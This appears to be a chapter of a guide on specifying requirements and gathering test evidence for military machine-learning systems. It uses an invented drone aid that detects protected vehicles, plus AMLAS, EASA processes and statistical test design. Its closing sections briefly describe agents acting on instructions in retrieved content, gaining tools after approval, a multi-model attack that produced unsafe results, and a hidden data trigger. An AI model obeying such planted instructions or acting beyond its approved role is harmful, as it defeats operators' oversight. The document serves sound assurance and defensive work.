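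Even this chain depends on facts about the world. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a 1997 argument by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson that a specification satisfies a requirement only when combined with knowledge of the setting. Suppose the altimeter measures height above the take-off point, and the drone flies over a valley 200 metres deep. The drone could be 550 metres above the road while the altimeter reads 350. Every test would pass, and the analyst would get no warning. The team therefore has to record the assumption about the altimeter with the requirements and link it to its own evidence.

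### Where the chain breaks

The Ministry of Defence warns that in machine learning, traceability in both directions is often lost at the low level. The ambulance detector has no low-level requirement because nobody knows how to define an ambulance in terms of pixels, which is the reason for using machine learning. Training produces the detailed design instead. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee that is writing an aviation standard for machine learning, describes this design as "not directly traceable to functional needs". In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) similarly says that passing requirements down from system to component may not fully describe learned behaviour.

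A reviewer tracing a requirement down the chain can see that the detector's outputs look right on test images, but cannot find where the developers built the requirement in. The reviewer also cannot trace back up the chain, because there is no way to say what any one of the learned numbers is for. This makes unwanted behaviour hard to find. For example, if most of the training photographs came from field hospitals, the detector might have learned to look for tents near the vehicle, but a reviewer would find no line of code about tents.

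The break affects only part of the system. The Ministry of Defence wants teams to document and trace any requirement that decomposes directly, just as they would for traditional software. In the aid, this covers the code that resizes images, draws boxes, records times and displays warnings. A team that treats the whole aid as "AI" and gives up on low-level requirements needlessly loses traceability for this code.

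For the learned behaviour, the directive instead requires the project to demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. The high-level requirement must describe the operating context, including how the training and test data should be distributed. Developers should also justify their design choices for the algorithm and trace them to requirements.

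This is a weaker kind of link than the one it replaces. If the altimeter assumption holds, code that follows the low-level requirement will give the warning. Good data and a suitable algorithm only make it likely that the detector will find ambulances, so the team still has to measure how often it does. The data requirements are useful mainly because they give a reason to expect the measured result to hold on new images and help the team look for the cause when it doesn't.

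### Four properties of data

The Ministry of Defence wants teams to show that their data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. It takes this list from a 2021 survey by Rob Ashmore, Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson. Each property can become a requirement that somebody can check with a count or a sample. The requirements for the aid below are invented.

Data are relevant if they suit the intended behaviour in the ODD. For the aid, a requirement could be that every training image shall be taken with the aid's type of camera, from a height of 100 to 400 metres, in daylight and without snow. A short program can check the camera, height and time in each image's metadata, and a person can check a sample for snow.

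Completeness means that the data cover the range of inputs the system could meet. The team could require at least 200 protected vehicles for each combination of marking (cross, crescent or crystal), height band (low or high) and terrain (road or open country). The 12 combinations would require at least 2,400 vehicles in total. The aid's existing collection would fail this requirement if, like its test set, it had no vehicles with a red crystal.

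Balance concerns what the model needs in order to learn. Rare cases may have to appear more often in the data than in the world, because a model can score well overall while getting them wrong. A suitable requirement would be that each of the three markings shall account for at least a quarter of the protected vehicles in the training data. This conflicts with completeness, since the ministry also wants complete data to reflect real-world distributions. The team can deal with the conflict by stating which proportions each data set should follow. Equal shares may be best for training, but an estimate of how many ambulances the aid will miss in a particular country has to come from data that reflects the markings in use there.

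Data are accurate if the sensor recordings and the labels people gave them both reflect the real world closely enough. The team could require that labellers overlook no more than two vehicles in a random sample of 1,000 protected vehicles identified from ground records. Label errors limit what a test can show. If the labellers overlooked 2 per cent of the ambulances, nobody could use their labels to prove that the software misses only 1 per cent, because the test would not count the overlooked vehicles.

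Where data are scarce, teams sometimes add synthetic images. The ministry advises checking these for features that a model can rely on but a person might not notice. A red crescent pasted onto a photograph of a lorry may look convincing, but its edges could be sharper than those of a painted one. The detector might then learn to find sharp edges and pass every test that uses images made in the same way.

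### AMLAS: six stages

Data requirements need to be part of a longer argument, which AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) provides. Researchers at the University of York published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account. Each of the six stages in AMLAS produces documents and data, called artefacts, which the team uses to fill in a template argument for that stage, so the team builds the safety case as it develops the model.

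| Stage | What the team does | Main artefacts it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which system safety requirements the learned component must meet | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component; the component's safety requirements |
| 2. Requirements | Translates these into requirements on a model | Machine learning safety requirements; results of validating them |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; a log of how the team made them |
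| 4. Learning | Trains models and selects one | The model; a development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model independently of its developers | Verification results; a justification of the verification data |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model in the real system | A log of assumptions; a report on the hardware and software; integration tests and results |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a driverless car that must recognise stop signs. In stage 1, the team considers the car's speed and braking distance, how many video frames will show each sign, and how well a careful human driver would do. It then sets three requirements, none of which depends on machine learning. The detector must find the sign in 95 per cent of frames when it is within 80 metres, wrongly report a sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres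 of its true position.

Stage 2 replaces the three with a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The score combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. The score must also hold across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign.

This translation is the weakest step in the example. In a combined score, better boxes can offset missed signs, so two models could both score 0.90 while only one of them finds enough signs. Paterson and colleagues recognise the problem and require the team to show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements. They also list how to define precise metrics as an open question. Three separate measures would be easier to trace.

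The 95 per cent figure is also ambiguous if the team counts all frames together. The detector might miss each sign in one frame out of 20, which would hardly matter because the car gets many chances to see it. Or it might miss one sign out of 20 in every frame where it appears, perhaps because a branch hangs in front of it, and the car would drive straight through the junction. The requirement should therefore apply to each sign separately.

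How the team meets the data requirements in stage 3 is as informative as the requirements themselves. One requirement is that the images show only signs found on British roads. The available images come from Germany, so the team removes the signs that Britain doesn't use. This meets the requirement as written, but most of the remaining signs will be on the right-hand side of the road, and British drivers look for them on the left. Another requirement is to have equal numbers of each sign. Some wildlife warnings are too rare, so the team merges them into one class, which balances the numbers but leaves the model unable to tell those signs apart.

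A third data requirement is that the data include every viable combination of the listed conditions. With four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage, there are 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. The team finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.

Many models may pass the internal tests, so in stage 4 the team picks the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections and records its reasons in the log. The verification data in stage 5 deliberately contain a larger share of hard cases than normal driving would, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. In stage 6, the computer in the car needs a compressed version of the model that stores its numbers less precisely, so the team repeats the verification on that computer. Likewise, if the aid's developers tested the detector on a large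 office machine and then installed it on a small drone, they would have to repeat the verification on the drone's computer.

Other teams have applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system for cars, a wildfire alert system and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that the sepsis team found the first two stages a significant challenge, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe. These cases show that people can follow the method in different fields, but they are weaker evidence that it makes systems safer. The York researchers are still evaluating how well it produces a clear safety case.

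### EASA's W-shaped process

Aviation regulators have developed a similar sequence. EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to data it has not seen, and be robust in all foreseeable conditions.

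Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They move down the left side as they decompose requirements, and up the right side as they test each level. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by the agency and a company that develops AI for aircraft, shows the V stretched into a W to make room for learning. The steps are roughly as follows:

1. Set the requirements for the learned component.
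2. Specify, collect and prepare the data.
3. Plan the learning process, then train the model.
4. Verify the learning process and its result.
5. Convert the trained model into the form that will run on the aircraft, called the inference model.
6. Verify the inference model and integrate it with the rest of the system.
7. Check the data and the learning again, independently.
8. Verify the requirements for the component, and then those for the larger system.

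The middle of the W is new. Developers have to verify the model before and after conversion, for the same reason that the York team repeats its tests on the car's computer.

EASA also adds a level, the "AI/ML constituent", between the system and its pieces of software. It consists of the model and the conventional code that prepares the model's inputs and handles its outputs. For the aid, it would include the code that resizes each image, the detector, and the code that turns the detector's results into boxes. The constituent is a practical place to attach requirements because it is the lowest level at which engineers can write them in the usual way.

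EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of this constituent. For example, the aid's system-level condition is daylight, but the detector receives only pixels, so its ODD might need to specify a minimum brightness. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA gives only limited guidance on translating such conditions and keeping the results traceable. A mistake in translation could easily go unnoticed, because each description may look sensible by itself. Armed forces have a further problem, since EASA wrote its process for civil aviation. At Airbus Defence and Space, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart have examined how to apply it to military products, concentrating on identifying requirements and defining the architecture.

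### Status of the aviation rules

As of early December 2026, the main documents are still drafts. EASA proposed specifications in November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act, and the comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

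In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules or logic) and advanced automation, which the 2024 issue left out.

The industry standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information should follow in June 2027. Developers can use the drafts for planning, but they cannot yet claim to comply with a finished standard.

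Aviation is dealing with lost traceability partly by keeping learned components away from the functions where a failure would be worst. In its 2024 paper, EASA says it will initially accept these components only where the software level is C or lower. The 2025 draft of the standard has the same limit for aircraft, but for air traffic software it goes one level higher than EASA would accept under the 2024 paper. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service.

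The draft standard also leaves human factors to a separate document, so for a system like the ambulance aid, it would omit half of the calculation.

### The analyst and the model together

Suppose the armed forces set an operational target that at most 1 protected vehicle in 1,000 may remain unmarked after an analyst has reviewed the image. (All figures for this target are invented.) The detector missed 3 per cent of protected vehicles in its earlier test, so the developers lower the confidence cut-off, which reduces the miss rate to 1 per cent. In a separate test, analysts viewing images without boxes overlook 10 per cent of protected vehicles.

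The developers multiply the two rates. One per cent of 10 per cent is 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000, which exactly meets the target. They write one requirement for the detector and another for the analysts, and link each requirement to a passed test.

Their multiplication is correct only if the two kinds of miss are independent, meaning that analysts are as likely to spot a vehicle the detector missed as any other vehicle. The formula that always holds is:

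share missed by both = (share the detector misses) × (share of those vehicles that analysts also miss)

If analysts miss half of the vehicles the detector misses, 0.5 per cent of vehicles (1 per cent × 50 per cent) would remain unmarked. That is five in 1,000, or five times the target.

The analysts' own test would not reveal this. The table shows two possibilities for 100,000 protected vehicles.

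| | Vehicles | Analysts overlook, if independent | Analysts overlook, if misses overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector finds | 99,000 | 9,900 | 9,500 |
| Detector misses | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Analysts overlook 10 per cent overall in both cases. If we know only the two separate rates, the share missed by both could be anything from zero to 1 per cent.

Some overlap is likely, because a vehicle half hidden by trees or covered in dust is hard for anyone to recognise. Separately written programs shared failures for a similar reason. The boxes may also make analysts less watchful, in which case the 10 per cent measured without boxes is too optimistic. Tan cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that over-reliance on automation affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it. EASA similarly warns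 that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

Dividing the 0.1 per cent target by the detector's 1 per cent miss rate gives 10 per cent, so analysts may miss at most a tenth of the vehicles that the detector misses. The missing requirement could read: "Working with the aid at normal operational pace, analysts shall mark at least 90% of the protected vehicles that the detector misses." It applies to the human and the machine together, so a team that writes requirements for each separately can easily leave it out. The Ministry of Defence requires an analysis of how a system divides its functions between people and AI, including the human's part in safety and performance, and this requirement should come out of that analysis.

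Even 90 per cent leaves no margin, because analysts can also delete a correct box. The target counts every vehicle that is unmarked after review, so the full calculation is:

share left unmarked = *m* × *h* + (1 − *m*) × *d*

Here *m* is the share of protected vehicles that the detector misses, *h* is the share of those that analysts also miss, and *d* is the share of correct boxes that analysts wrongly delete. If *m* is 1 per cent and *h* is 10 per cent, the first part uses up the whole allowance, and analysts could never delete a correct box. If *h* is 5 per cent, they can wrongly delete about one correct box in 2,000. The lower cut-off makes that limit hard to meet, because it also puts boxes around 20 per cent of ordinary lorries, and analysts who delete many false boxes will sometimes delete a correct one.

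Suppose a trial shows that analysts do miss half. To meet the target through software alone, the developers would have to reduce the detector's miss rate below 0.2 per cent. They could also have analysts search each image before the boxes appear. That would stop the boxes from influencing the search, but it would not make a dusty ambulance easier to see, and it would take time the commander may not have. A thermal camera might help more if it shows vehicles that neither the detector nor the analyst can make out in an ordinary image.

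The trial needs vehicles that the detector actually missed. Deleting boxes from vehicles it found is easier to organise and a good check on whether analysts are paying attention. But vehicles the detector found are probably easier for analysts to see too, so the result may be too optimistic. Genuine misses take longer to collect, because a detector with a 1 per cent miss rate produces only one for every hundred protected vehicles.

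### Hazards and derived requirements

The requirement on analysts is a derived requirement, which comes from design choices or hazard analysis and not directly from the user's request. The hazard analysis that the Ministry of Defence requires should cover the ways training data can be wrong. Teams must report any new hazards, as derived requirements, to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system. The software team often cannot remove these hazards alone.

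A choice about image size shows how this works (the figures are again invented). To process each image within two seconds, the developers shrink it to a quarter of its width and height. When the drone is at 400 metres, a red crescent one metre wide is ten pixels wide in the original image but only two and a half after shrinking. If tests show that the detector needs eight pixels, the team has a derived requirement that every emblem shall be at least eight pixels wide in the image the detector receives. With the smaller images, the drone could fly no higher than 125 metres. The software team cannot impose that limit by itself, because a lower drone is easier to shoot down. Someone with authority over the whole system must choose between a lower drone, a slower aid and a faster computer.

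Derived requirements need careful trace links. The commander did not ask for eight pixels, so a reviewer who looks only for a link to a user's request may think the requirement is unnecessary and delete it. The requirement should link upwards to the hazard (a missed ambulance) and to the design choice that made it necessary (the smaller image).

Hazard analysis can also miss hazards that become obvious in use. Paterson and colleagues describe some that emerged only when a system to support prostate cancer diagnosis was deployed. In one, the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue. It would have passed a test that counted correct diagnoses. The aid could fail in a similar way if it drew one box around two ambulances parked side by side and an analyst took them for a single vehicle. The team would therefore need a derived requirement for one box per vehicle.

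### Models whose training data the user cannot inspect

The data requirements assume that the team can examine the training data. Suppose the aid's developers buy access to a general-purpose language model to write a one-sentence summary of each marked image for the planners. The company that trained the model does not disclose the vast collection of text and images it used, so the developers cannot count the ambulances in it or check the labels. AMLAS is of limited help because Paterson and colleagues focus mainly on more traditional models.

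The Ministry of Defence's directive requires teams to record where their data came from, including third parties' data, so a buyer who cannot see the data cannot meet the rule as written. The directive's cover note allows for such cases and advises teams to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Before anyone reuses a model, the risk owner must also have enough information about its assumptions, its known errors and the conditions it was intended for to understand the risk. Suppliers who build on third-party software must explain why that software has not undermined confidence in their product.

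What the team can still specify is how the model's outputs enter its work. Tan proposes a way to do this for engineering tasks. For each task, engineers record the requirement, how they will decide whether to accept the AI's output, and what happens if they reject it. The decision can come from a fixed check by a program, a statistical test or an authorised person. The requirements for the aid's summaries might be:

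- The number of protected vehicles in the summary shall equal the number of boxes that the analyst confirmed.
- The summary shall use only approved sentence forms, none of which describes a vehicle as cleared for attack.
- If a summary fails either check, planners shall receive a plain table of vehicle counts instead.
- The supplier shall not change the version of the model without the project's agreement.

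An ordinary program can check the first two, regardless of how the model produced the sentence. Tan tried the approach on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written program that defined the part's shape passed all 23 checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was precise enough, so Tan's rules sent that question to an engineer instead of recording a pass. A program can establish that an output meets the written criteria, but not that the criteria capture everything the requirement was meant to cover.

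For statistical acceptance, Tan sets a maximum error rate among the answers the system accepts and a minimum share of cases in which it must accept an answer. Without the minimum share, a system could meet the error limit by rejecting nearly everything. Both limits hold only for the model version tested and for inputs similar to those in the test.

Using another language model as the checker repeats the mistake of multiplying the detector's miss rate by the analysts', because it assumes that the two models' errors are independent. Tan cites research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models, which found that their errors were substantially correlated, and that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Two models that agree may therefore both be wrong for the same reason.

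The four data properties still apply, but to the test data. The team can collect its own relevant, complete, balanced and accurately labelled images, and keep them unpublished so that they are unlikely to be in the supplier's training data. Good results on these images would support claims about the model's performance on similar images. They would provide little evidence of whether the supplier obtained its training data lawfully, or whether somebody had tampered with the data so that the model fails when a rare trigger appears. The buyer needs evidence from the supplier to answer those questions, and the ministry advises teams to consider access to data when they write the contract.

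Checks on outputs work well for the summaries because the analyst's boxes already give the correct number of vehicles. They would not work if the team used the general-purpose model to find the ambulances. A program that could reliably detect when the model had missed an ambulance would itself be an ambulance detector, and the team could use that instead.

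## Gathering evidence strong enough for each requirement

Once requirements are specific enough to check, the team has to decide what kind of evidence each one needs. Testing the ambulance aid on a thousand images can show how often it misses vehicles, but the team needs other evidence that the software never exports an image without its warning line and that an officer with the right authority accepted the remaining misses.

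### Four kinds of evidence

Tan distinguishes four kinds of evidence. A proof shows mathematically that a claim holds in every case it covers. Empirical data come from observation and carry statistical uncertainty. An authorised decision is a recorded decision by a person or body with the authority to make it. A supported engineering assumption is a claim that engineers have not proved but have good reason to believe from reviews, tests or past experience. Tan developed the scheme for engineers who use AI in design work, but it also suits requirements on deployed systems.

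| Requirement or condition for the aid | Kind of evidence | What would support it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every exported image carries the line about unboxed vehicles | Proof | A mathematical check of the export code for every possible image | Whether planners read the line |
| The detector misses fewer than 1% of protected vehicles | Empirical data | A test on enough independent, representative vehicles | Whether the rate holds in other conditions |
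| Someone with the right authority accepts the remaining misses | Authorised decision | A signed and dated record, with reasons | Whether the decision was wise |
| The altimeter gives the drone's height above the ground | Engineering assumption | The maker's documents and a check flight over hills | Terrain or faults that nobody considered |

Tan reserves the word "discharged" for conditions that have been proved. A team can satisfy the others only "with stated evidence". If a checking program gets all 500 test examples right, that supports its correctness but doesn't prove it. The distinction lets later readers of the record see where doubt remains and what they would have to re-examine. In Tan's scheme, AI may take part in a task only when every condition has evidence of an adequate kind.

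Teams often go wrong by offering one kind of evidence where they need another. A committee's approval doesn't lower the aid's miss rate. For Tan, likewise, a human sign-off establishes that an authorised person accepted something, not that it is correct. Test data also can't settle whether missing one ambulance in a hundred is acceptable, because somebody has to decide that.

Even a valid proof shows only that the software meets the requirement as engineers restated it in formal terms. For example, engineers could prove that every exported image contains the warning text, but planners would not see the text if the software printed it in white on a white border.

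Most requirements need several kinds of evidence. The 1 per cent limit on misses needs a count from a test, an assumption that the test images resemble real ones, and a decision that 1 per cent is low enough. The counting program needs evidence too, since a badly written one might count an ambulance as found when a box merely touches its bumper. Recording these separately is worthwhile because a good count is of little use if the assumption behind it is false.

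### How many tests are enough

Suppose the developers retrain the detector and want to show that it now misses fewer than 1 per cent of protected vehicles, the limit they derived from the operational target. They test it on *n* vehicles and it misses none. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of a run without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

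upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If a detector misses none of 100 vehicles in a test, the upper bound on its true miss rate is about 3 per cent. A detector with a miss rate above this bound would pass the test without a miss less than one time in 20. The developers still cannot rule out that the detector misses one ambulance in 40.

Tan calculates that showing a miss rate below 1 per cent takes 299 tests without a miss, and showing one below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. With one miss, the 1 per cent threshold takes 473 tests, and with two it takes 628. By the same arithmetic, showing the one-in-a-billion rates of aviation would take far too many tests to be feasible.

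The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that the team draws the vehicles at random from the conditions in which it will use the aid. It also assumes that the labels are correct, that the software stays the same throughout, and that the team fixes the number of tests and the number of permitted misses before it starts.

Teams will be tempted to break that last rule because good detectors often fail a short test that allows no misses. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 tests without a miss. If a team plans 299 tests, sees one miss, and adds 174 more that all succeed, the result looks like an ordinary pass on 473 tests. But a detector with a true miss rate of exactly 1 per cent would get through this two-stage procedure 7.6 per cent of the time, not 5 per cent. A larger test that permits some misses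 is fairer to good detectors. With about 1,950 tests and up to 12 misses allowed, the detector with a 0.5 per cent miss rate would pass about four times in five, and the risk of passing one with a true miss rate of 1 per cent or more would still be no more than 5 per cent.

### When 3,000 frames are worth 194 tests

Suppose the developers instead test the detector on 3,000 video frames, each showing one protected vehicle, and it misses none. (The figures for this test are invented.) Since 3,000 is more than 2,995, they report a miss rate below 0.1 per cent, a tenth of what the requirement allows.

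The frames come from 100 clips of 30 frames each, and each clip follows a single vehicle. If the detector recognises the vehicle in the first frame, it will probably recognise it in the second, because the angle, the light and the dust have hardly changed. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping reduces the effective number of tests. For clips of equal length, it is:

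design effect = 1 + (frames per clip − 1) × within-clip correlation

If the correlation is 0, a miss in one frame doesn't change the chance of a miss in the clip's other frames. A correlation of 1 means that the detector finds the vehicle in all 30 frames or in none. At 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so 3,000 frames provide as much evidence as about 194 independent tests. The upper bound is then about 1.5 per cent, so the developers have not shown that the detector meets the 1 per cent limit.

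| Within-clip correlation | Design effect | Effective tests | Upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 3.0% |

The result depends heavily on the correlation, which cannot be estimated from this test because there were no misses to check for clustering. The developers could estimate it from the misses of an earlier version. The calculation also assumes that the clips are independent and that every pair of frames within a clip has the same correlation. Using the effective number of tests in the formula for a clean run is an approximation, because the design effect describes the uncertainty of an average.

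A more cautious method treats each clip as one test, so the result does not depend on the correlation between frames. With no misses in 100 clips, the developers can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 3 per cent of such clips would contain a miss. The share of frames missed cannot be larger than the share of clips with a miss, so the 3 per cent bound also applies to frames.

Making each clip longer hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.5 a clip counts as no more than two independent tests, however long it is. The developers should film more vehicles instead, and 155 clips of 30 frames would give them the 299 effective tests they need. They should also check how the clips relate to each other. If 40 of them show the same two ambulances at one training ground, the effective number of tests is lower.

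### Covering the ODD and its subgroups

A large test can still leave out conditions that matter. Richard and colleagues describe an approach from driverless cars in which the team declares the conditions of use, samples them systematically, and claims coverage only for those conditions.

For the aid, the team might list three markings, three times of day, and five conditions with two options each: low or high drone, road or open country, moving or parked vehicle, clean or dusty paint, and clear or partly hidden view. That gives 288 combinations, too many to test thoroughly. But nine well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of conditions at least once, such as a red crescent with dusty paint. Testing pairs will find failures caused by one condition or by two in combination. It may miss a failure that needs three, such as a dusty red crescent behind a tree. Testing each pair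 only once also doesn't give a useful estimate of a miss rate.

The share of each condition in the test data matters, as well as which conditions are included. Suppose, as an invented example, that the detector misses 4 per cent of dusty vehicles and 0.5 per cent of clean ones. If half of the test vehicles are dusty, the overall miss rate is 2.25 per cent. If only a tenth of the vehicles in the region where the drone will fly are dusty, the miss rate there is 0.85 per cent. Both figures are correct, but only the second is relevant to a requirement about use in that region. If a report gives its coverage as "40,000 images" or "200 flight hours", without a table of conditions and their shares, readers cannot tell whether its miss rate reflects the mix of conditions in use.

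Each subgroup needs enough vehicles to support its own result. The harm mitigation requirement allows the aid to miss at most 5 per cent of vehicles in each combination of marking and height band. To support that, a test needs 59 independent vehicles in each of the six groups, or 354 in total, with no misses. The earlier test had only ten vehicles with a red crescent in the higher band, so even with no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate for that group would have been 26 per cent.

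Reviewers should be suspicious when a team chooses its groups after seeing the results. If a detector's true miss rate were 5 per cent in all six groups, at least one group would have about a one in four chance of passing the 59-vehicle test by luck. A team that could choose which groups to report could then present that pass as evidence. Listing the groups beforehand and reporting all of them prevents this.

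### Verification data that the developers have not used

The data for the final test should be new to both the model and the people who built it. Developers usually know to keep test images out of training, but this is easy to get wrong with video. If they shuffle all the frames and set aside a tenth for testing, nearly every test frame will have a near-duplicate in the training data, and the detector can score well by memorizing particular ambulances. The team should split the data by flight, or preferably by place and date.

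People can also carry information from the test into the model. Suppose the developers run 30 versions of the detector on the same verification images and keep the best. They have chosen a model that suits those images partly by chance, even though they never trained on them. Someone outside the development team should therefore hold the verification data and record every use.

A large fall in performance on fresh data is a common sign that the separation failed. If the detector finds 99.8 per cent of vehicles in the verification images but only 93 per cent on the next flight in similar conditions (invented figures), the verification images were probably not independent. Another warning sign is that nobody can say how many times the developers looked at the results before the reported run.

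### Outside the ODD and against an enemy

The Ministry of Defence requires safe behaviour on inputs from outside the ODD, which is different from performing well on them. For the aid, safe behaviour could mean showing a notice that tells the analyst to search the image without help. The team should therefore count how often the notice fails to appear at dusk. It should also count how often the notice appears in good daylight, because analysts would learn to ignore it if there were too many false notices.

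The most informative test cases lie near the edges of the ODD, such as a drone at 395 or 405 metres, the half hour around sunset, or a field with patches of snow. A team that tests only pitch-black images and deep snow has chosen the cases the software recognises most easily. The team also should not count it as a pass if the detector finds most ambulances at dusk. That result may justify a wider ODD later, but it does not show that the aid warns people when it should.

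Tests against an enemy need different reasoning because an enemy does not choose inputs at random. An enemy might paint red crosses on ammunition lorries, or spread out red and white tarpaulins to cause so many false detections that analysts stop checking them. Random tests estimate how often the detector fails when nobody is trying to fool it, but an enemy who finds a pattern that fools it can use that pattern every time.

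The formula for a clean run is therefore of limited use here. If testers try 299 attacks and all fail, the 1 per cent bound covers only attacks drawn in the same way. In Srivastava's refund example, 60 failed attempts supported a claim about the refund check, but a cleverer attacker could still have found one that worked. The record should include what the testers knew about the software, how long they had, and whether they could adapt after each failure. If they only worked through a published list of attacks, they checked for known weaknesses but made little effort to find new ones.

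### Trials with the people who will use the system

The operational target depends on analysts as well as the detector, so the project needs trials with both. The trials should use serving analysts with ordinary training, working at the same pace and for the same shift length as in an operation. If the developers' colleagues instead examine images for 20 minutes, knowing that each contains an ambulance, the aid will look much better than it is.

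Trials with people have the same grouping problem as video. In an invented example, ten analysts each examine 30 vehicles that the detector missed, and they find all 300. An analyst who is careful with one image is probably careful with the next. If the correlation within each analyst's results is 0.1, the 300 results provide about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the upper bound on the analysts' miss rate is nearly 4 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Adding analysts would improve the estimate more than adding images.

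The trial also has to include errors by the aid, which should be convincing. Tan cites a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. If the aid gave a reason for each box, such as "red cross on roof", some analysts might keep a wrong box they would otherwise have deleted.

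How often analysts agree with the aid is a poor measure of success. Richard and colleagues point out that people approve more of a system's recommendations both when it becomes more reliable and when approving becomes a habit. They recommend measuring how often operators reject a recommendation and recording why. If analysts accept nearly everything in a trial that contains many planted errors, the human check is not working.

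### Systems that choose their own steps

These methods suit a detector, which takes in an image and returns bounding boxes. Armed forces are also buying agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose which tools to use and what to look up. In June 2026 the US defence department announced Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for the system.

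Richard and colleagues examined whether current methods are enough to keep a promise like that. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They observe that testers collect evidence from a particular version of a system, under particular conditions, at selected points and with particular measures. The results apply to the system in the field only if each of these matches what happens there. Agents weaken the match in several ways by undermining eight assumptions behind the established methods.

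| What established methods assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | Similar requests can lead to very different chains of action |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent decides what to look up, and what it finds may contain instructions |
| The connected tools and platforms are fixed before use | The agent can gain new tools and helpers after approval |
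| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Small early differences grow, and memory links one run to the next |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation develops |
| Tested parts are a good guide to the whole | Each agent works from text that another agent has just written |
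| A human operator can step in | The agent may act too fast, or in too many places, for anyone to follow |

One scenario shows how sampling can go wrong. An agent that recommends how to move units around a theatre of war proposes two moves. The first moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. The second moves the unit that screens the main force an hour before that force attacks, which would leave the main force exposed. A tester who treats both as "reassignments" might sample only the first and learn nothing about the second.

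In another scenario, an agent tracks ships at sea and passes its picture of them from one watch officer to the next. It includes its own inferences along with its observations, and the new officer cannot tell them apart. The agent now behaves differently than it did when the testers approved it. But nobody has changed its software, so the usual procedure does not require a new test.

If an agent keeps its memory between runs, 299 clean runs may also count as far fewer independent tests, just as the 3,000 frames did. Richard and colleagues note that correlated errors make uncertainty look smaller than it is, even when the average is about right. Clearing the memory before each run would remove that link between runs, but the team would then be testing a version of the agent that nobody intends to use.

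They mainly recommend giving up broad claims, such as that the agent is safe for command and control, and supporting narrower ones. They propose ten narrower claims, three of which concern what the agent may do. The team should limit the agent to a stated role, check its intermediate steps as well as its final answer, and have a separate program check high-consequence actions against fixed rules before the agent takes them. For example, a rule for an agent that arranges drone flights could block any message to a weapon system. Evidence that the rule holds would come mostly from examining the program that enforces it.

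Three more claims concern change over time. Testers have the agent repeat the same task, keeping its version, tools and starting memory fixed, to learn how much its behavior normally varies. If they later see a larger difference, they can change one item in its memory at a time to find the cause. They also need to show that a correction reaches every place the agent has stored or sent the mistaken information.

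The remaining four are about groups of agents. Testers should examine the whole group, test the messages between agents, plant known faults to see how far they spread, and look for behaviour that no single agent shows. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 per cent of the time from either model alone. Such effects can be difficult to measure. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

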